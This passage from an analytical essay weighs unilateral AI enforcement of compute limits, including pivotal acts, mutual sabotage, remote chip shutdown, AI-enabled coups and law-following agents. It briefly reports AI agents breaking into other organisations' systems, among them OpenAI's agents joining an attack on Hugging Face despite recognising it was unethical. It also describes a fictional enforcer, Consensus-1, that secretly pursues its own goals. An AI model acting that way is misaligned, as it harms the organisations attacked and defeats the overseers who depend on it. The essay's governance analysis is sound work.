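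| **No such law or agreement permits it** | A company's AI agent copies a file from a rival's server | A company destroys its rivals' chips |

An intervention is unilateral if the parties it coerces have not consented to it and no law they share with the intervener permits it. Thirty allied governments can therefore intervene unilaterally, while a single government carrying out a measure under a treaty with the target is not acting unilaterally.

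One legal system may permit what another forbids. Under American law, the president can order covert action abroad by signing a written finding and reporting it to the intelligence committees of Congress. This procedure establishes who in the US government is responsible, but it doesn't mean the target state has consented.

### Companies, governments and rivals

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objects mainly to who would carry out a pivotal act. His *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) addresses the idea that an AI company should forcibly shut down all other AGI projects by hacking them, destroying their hardware, turning the public against them or threatening them. He argues that the plan does harm years before anyone can carry it out. The company's staff come to distrust outsiders and then one another. Competitors who hear of the plan fear for their property and even their safety, so they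 race harder and take more risks. If the company gets a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before a rival can stop them.

Critch wants "humanity" to develop tools for destroying hardware in emergencies, such as when an AI system has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible nation is developing AGI unsafely. His example is a weapon that disables electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He would keep such weapons away from AI companies, but he does not settle which government may use them. Using one against an irresponsible nation would still be unilateral intervention unless that nation had consented or the Security Council had authorised it.

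Critch instead proposes that companies demonstrate alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate them. A commenter on his post replied that people plan pivotal acts because they doubt that anyone can persuade governments, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Events in 2026 partly support both views. AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, which is the kind of evidence Critch had in mind, but the September agreement between the United States and China still included no inspections or limits on training.

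Commenters on the LessWrong copy of Critch's post argued that melting every GPU would not be enough, because factories could make more. To prevent that without causing society to collapse, the developer would have to win over existing governments or become a government itself. The single act would turn into a permanent system of enforcement, with the same problems of evidence, error and authority as any other enforcer.

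In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch says he favours a large change of course for humanity as a whole but objects to one person, institution or AI system trying to bring it about alone. According to a commenter's summary of the debate under the follow-up, Yudkowsky doubted that Critch's example, an "AI immune system", could work without steps that most people would find politically unacceptable.

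Otto Barten's *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023) starts from Yudkowsky's premise that one safe AI does not stop others from building an unsafe one. Since the leading companies do not appear to plan pivotal acts, Barten concludes that governments will have to restrict hardware or data even if researchers learn to make AI safe, and that they could apply the same restrictions to the leading companies. He considers a pivotal act illegal whether a company or a state carries it out, but thinks that regulation by states with help from AI would "probably" be legal. He gives no legal reasons. Legality depends largely on where the enforcement takes place, since Congress could authorise an AI system to suspend chips in Virginia but could not make the same command lawful in Malaysia under international law.

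A commenter on Barten's post warned that a regime able to prevent unauthorised AI forever would have to be more stable than any state in history, and that it could make an oppressive government permanent. Barten replied that democracy and free expression would survive, and that the rules would restrict only some industries and researchers. The commenter then asked what institution could stop dangerous AI without also being able to silence dissidents. Barten's reply is convincing for rules about large clusters, because an agency that counts H100s in data centres learns little about people's politics. The reply would be less convincing if the rules ever had to cover ordinary office computers.

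In another discussion on LessWrong in 2023, a participant rejected the contrast between regulation and pivotal acts, writing that "a conventional moratorium that actually helps is also a pivotal act". The participant argued that governments would achieve what Yudkowsky wants if they agreed to halt dangerous development for as long as researchers needed, and that limited AI systems could help them by improving cybersecurity and control over compute. Another participant answered that tools powerful enough to gain much time would be unilateral in effect even if a government used them. Such tools, this participant argued, would catch nearly everyone with influence over the future unprepared and lead to distrust and conflict.

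The two were answering different questions. A moratorium could have the same effect as a pivotal act and still be based on consent. The warning about distrust is persuasive when a government acts by surprise, but much less so when it enforces a treaty whose members knew in advance what would happen to violators.

### From monitoring to suppression

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described in 2022 how monitoring could lead in stages to suppression. He imagined a company about to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world, and an agency that tracks such projects. The agency could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body set up by treaty. At first it monitors developers, encourages them to take precautions and helps them share safety research. Once the company has a powerful system it can trust, the company and the agency use it to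 reduce the danger from less careful developers.

If that fails, the agency might urge governments to suppress dangerous AI worldwide, if necessary by cyberattack or the threat of military force. AI could help them by developing better surveillance and weapons. Karnofsky also considers using an AI system that has a real chance of causing a catastrophe, if others are about to release something worse. He regards this as a last resort and warns that anyone in that position will be biased towards thinking the world is better off if they act first.

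A feature that lets others monitor or shut down a chip could serve a voluntary agreement at the first stage and a forcible ban at the last. The difference is whether the developer or its government agreed to the feature's use. Karnofsky assumes that the company and the agency both mean well and trust each other, and he says less about who would stop them if they didn't.

Rivals might also restrain one another without any agency. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival tries to use it to gain permanent dominance. If every major power expects this, none can safely make the attempt. They call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The measures range from spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical attacks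 on data centres. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend that states make clear which projects would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities and improve transparency, including through AI-assisted inspections.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak on timing, because a saboteur has to recognise a secret project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an obvious attack. Nobody can rule out hidden sites with tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, and a state that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its chips or spread them over many sites. Sabotage may also delay the target by only weeks if it has saved copies of its model and can resume training elsewhere.

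Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are partly describing what states would do anyway, and the threat of sabotage might push rivals towards a verifiable agreement. But a state can expect an attack without consenting to it, so mutual sabotage is still unilateral intervention by several states against one another.

### Whether effective enforcement has to be unilateral

The claim that AI enforcement stops being ordinary regulation once it works can be written as an argument:

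1. An effective restriction on dangerous AI must bind every actor able to build it.
2. The tools that governments have now cannot do that.
3. AI could.
4. Anything that could do it would coerce states that never consented.
5. Effective AI enforcement is therefore unilateral intervention.

Whether a restriction must bind everyone depends on its purpose. American export controls are meant to limit the computing power available to China, and they can do so even though smugglers supply perhaps a third of the compute there. A rule meant to prevent a single catastrophic project has far less room for failure. Suppose ten actors could build a catastrophic model and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of evading enforcement and doing so. If their chances are independent, then:

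Chance that at least one succeeds within ten years = 1 − 0.99^(10 × 10) ≈ 63%

A commenter on Barten's post disputes that one success would be fatal, arguing that people with a safe, powerful AI could build defences against later, dangerous ones, for example by detecting engineered diseases and fixing software flaws before attackers find them. Barten expects attackers to keep the advantage. If the commenter is right, a restriction only has to last until the defences are ready, and one that is sometimes evaded might be enough.

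The number of capable actors also grows as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, it falls by a factor of 256 in six years. A model that takes just over a year to train on 750 H100s could then be trained in the same time on three. The trend may not last that long, especially if restrictions on compute also slow research into algorithms. If it does last, an enforcer would eventually be inspecting offices and homes as well as data centres, and Barten's assurance about freedom would no longer hold.

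The second premise is well supported for a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could evade the technical layers of verification until research advances considerably, and hundreds of thousands to millions of existing AI chips have no known owner. However, part of the shortfall in verification is political. Scher and Thiergart judged that inspectors with access could begin counting chips immediately, but governments have not given them that access, which better software would not provide.

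The claim that AI could enforce the restrictions on everyone has the least evidence behind it. An enforcer would have to find every hidden cluster, stop the work there and prevent the owners from starting again, all against opponents who also have AI. The systems of 2026 can do much less than this. They can match company records and classify workloads under test conditions. Yudkowsky also thinks that any AI able to do the job would itself be dangerous, so a government would have to trust it before using it to make the world safe.

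Less powerful AI could still help by inspecting secret code without revealing it, speeding up proofs of how a developer trained a model, or helping engineers design better seals for hardware. These tools make it easier for willing states to check one another, but they do not give anyone power over a state that refuses.

Such tools weaken the fourth premise, which assumes that some capable state will refuse to take part. Few countries can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so an agreement among those few could restrict supply to everyone else. International law generally allows a state to refuse to sell, but refusing to sell does not affect chips that others already own. Smaller countries might also join only because they would otherwise lose access to AI, in which case their consent would be fairly weak.

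Such an agreement might turn out like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Almost every state has joined that treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal. All four have nuclear weapons. Still, the treaty is widely credited with limiting their spread. A similar treaty on AI could greatly reduce the number of dangerous projects, but a few states would probably stay outside it.

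The argument therefore holds only for an enforcer that undertakes to stop every dangerous project, because it has to be ready to coerce any capable state that refuses to join. An enforcer doesn't need to be ready to do this if it aims to delay such projects, or if it works only on its own territory and in states that have agreed.

### Six cases

"AI enforcement" covers measures with very little in common. The table compares six of them by their legal basis, the consent of those affected, advance notice, review before the measure takes effect, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the harm is proportionate to the danger.

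| Measure | Legal basis | Consent | Notice | Prior review | Reversible | Proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ranks export licence applications | Export statute | Not needed; the agency acts at home | Yes | An official decides | Yes | Yes |
| A chip stops when its licence lapses | Contract or condition of sale | The buyer's, at purchase | Yes, the expiry date | Only if someone reviews refusals to renew | Yes, by renewal | Depends on how many chips stop |
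| An AI system disables chips abroad on its own finding | Uncertain at home, probably none abroad | None | None | None | Only if the system can restore the chips | Rarely; suspending an account does less harm |
| Rivals jointly build an AI enforcer | Treaty | The rivals' only | Yes | Of the design, perhaps not of each action | Only if they can switch it off | Depends on the powers they give it |
| A state secretly sabotages a project | Perhaps domestic law | None | None | Secret, within one government | Often not | Only against a grave and immediate danger, if then |
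| A company disables its competitors | None | None | None | None | Often not | No independent body judges |

Using AI to rank licence applications is ordinary regulation with faster processing. An exporter whose application is ranked last may wait longer, but an official still has to decide and can look at the evidence.

A lapsing licence is also fairly mild when it affects one customer, but it becomes more severe as more customers lose their licences together. Suppose a country has a million chips with 90-day licences, and equal numbers expire each day. If the supplier stops renewing them, about 11,000 chips will stop working each day until all of them have stopped, including the ones that run hospital software. Every buyer agreed to the terms, but a buyer with no other source of advanced chips had little choice. Refusing to renew licences for a whole country would be a major act of economic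 coercion, and an AI system should not be able to make that decision.

Automatically disabling chips abroad is much harder to defend, even when it affects only 1,000 of them. The United States could breach Malaysia's sovereignty without any official having chosen to do so, and Malaysia would have no chance to object beforehand. Designing the chips to shut down only when the order carries both American and Malaysian signatures could remedy this, because the measure would then rest on Malaysia's consent. Getting the second signature would take time, but suspending the tenant's account could stop the work in the meantime.

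The joint enforcer comes from *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues written as a story. In one of its endings, American and Chinese AI systems design a common successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to keep the peace between the two countries. Both governments accept it, but Consensus-1, like the systems that designed it, is secretly pursuing its own goals, and it later kills almost everyone. The story shows how an enforcer could have both governments' consent and still be outside their control because neither understood what it had agreed to, though it is not evidence that this would happen.

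Even an honest joint enforcer cannot restrain a government that wants to cheat if either government can switch it off, but if neither can, nobody can correct its mistakes. A reasonable compromise would let either side switch it off only in a way that immediately alerts the other. Switching it off would then resemble withdrawing from a treaty, and the other side could respond before the first had gained much. The rest of the world would also need a say, since an enforcer that acted in Malaysia with only American and Chinese consent would still be intervening unilaterally there.

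Secret sabotage fails most of the tests in the table, so its defenders have to rely on proportionality. That test offers little protection when people expect a catastrophe. In the earlier rule for closing a site before inspection, *C* was the harm of closing a lawful site and *H* the harm that a site in breach would do. If a government believes that *H* is 10,000 times *C*, the probability of a breach only has to exceed:

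*C* ÷ (*C* + *H*) = 1 ÷ 10,001 ≈ 0.01%

In the example of 10,000 data centres, even the sites that raised no alarm had a 0.05 per cent chance of being in breach (5 in 9,410). The rule would therefore justify closing all 10,000. The calculation leaves out retaliation and the chance that sabotage fails, but a sufficiently frightened government can choose a value of *H* large enough to outweigh both. A promise to act proportionately does little to limit sabotage unless someone other than the saboteur estimates the danger, which is impossible when the operation is secret.

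A company that disabled its competitors would have no public authority. Under American law, damaging someone else's computers without permission is a crime, even in response to an attack. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have let victims of hacking enter an attacker's network in limited circumstances, but neither passed. The company would also have a commercial interest in judging its rivals dangerous. Critch's objections apply most strongly here, because competitors who feared such an attack could prepare for it or attack first.

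### Orders that nobody refuses

A measure could pass every test in the table and still be dangerous if the government that controls it turned against its own citizens. Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this safeguard by replacing soldiers and officials with systems that obey whoever is in charge.

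A simple calculation shows what would be lost. Suppose an unlawful order to shut down an opposition group's computers needs the cooperation of 20 officials, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing:

Chance that at least one refuses = 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

If an AI system does most of the work and only two officials are needed, the chance falls to 19 per cent. Real refusals are not independent, since a leader can choose loyal staff and people often follow their colleagues. A leader can also replace those who refuse, but a refusal can be useful even when it does not stop the order. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the next official carried out the order. Their departure alarmed the public, and Nixon resigned ten months later.

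The more a chip enforcement system can shut down, the more it would add to this danger. A system that can only suspend AI training would be of little use in a coup, but one that can disable any AI chip could stop the AI services of a newspaper or a court. Such a system would become more useful to an aspiring dictator as more of the economy came to depend on these chips.

One remedy is to require the legislature's consent before the executive deploys a system that can carry out coercive measures without a person approving each one. Lawmakers could limit which hardware the system may affect, where it may act and who controls access to it. But it is hard to define such systems in a way that keeps the executive from avoiding the vote. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to withdraw American forces from "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. In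 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. The same argument could exempt AI agents, which face no such risk, so a consent law should depend on what the system can do to its targets rather than on the danger to the government's own people. A legislature can also consent to abuse, as Germany's did in 1933 when it allowed Hitler's government to make laws without parliament.

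*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes another remedy. It argues that developers should build AI agents, especially those that work for governments, to refuse certain unlawful orders. Such an agent would restore some of the protection that reluctant officials provide. It could also check more law than an official has time to read. In the Robodebt scheme, for instance, it could have found the tribunal rulings that averaged income did not prove a debt.

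Current systems do not refuse reliably. OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised it was unethical. Even a reliable agent would need to know what the law is, and lawyers disagree about whether BIS had authority for parts of the remote-access rule. An agent that refused every order of doubtful legality would block much legitimate enforcement. If it instead accepted the executive's own legal advice, a government could get it to obey by having a lawyer write a memo saying the order was legal. A workable rule might be for the agent to refuse orders that a court has forbidden or that plainly violate a statute, and to refer doubtful ones to a judge before doing anything irreversible.

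The government could also retrain the agent to be more obedient. To prevent this, a body outside the executive could keep a fingerprint of the approved model and compare it with the one in use. The same body should receive a report of each refusal. If only the official who gave the order knew of the refusal, that official could quietly try another system, and the public would get no warning like the one in 1973.

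Expiry dates would force lawmakers to reconsider a system after seeing how officials use it. But expiry dates are a weak safeguard on their own, because legislatures often renew emergency powers. Congress repeatedly extended a section of the 2001 Patriot Act that let the FBI obtain business records in security investigations, and apart from a brief lapse in June 2015, the section stayed in force until March 2020. Investigations already under way could still use it after that.

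Chips would allow a stricter kind of expiry, because the keys that sign shutdown orders could stop working when the legal authority ends, so a government could not keep using them after losing a vote. Engineers would have to decide in advance what happens to the chips at that point. If the chips need regular licences to run, the end of the authority would stop them all, and lawmakers would feel compelled to renew it whatever they thought of the system. The chips should instead go back to running without a licence, although a developer planning a prohibited training run could then wait for the authority to expire.
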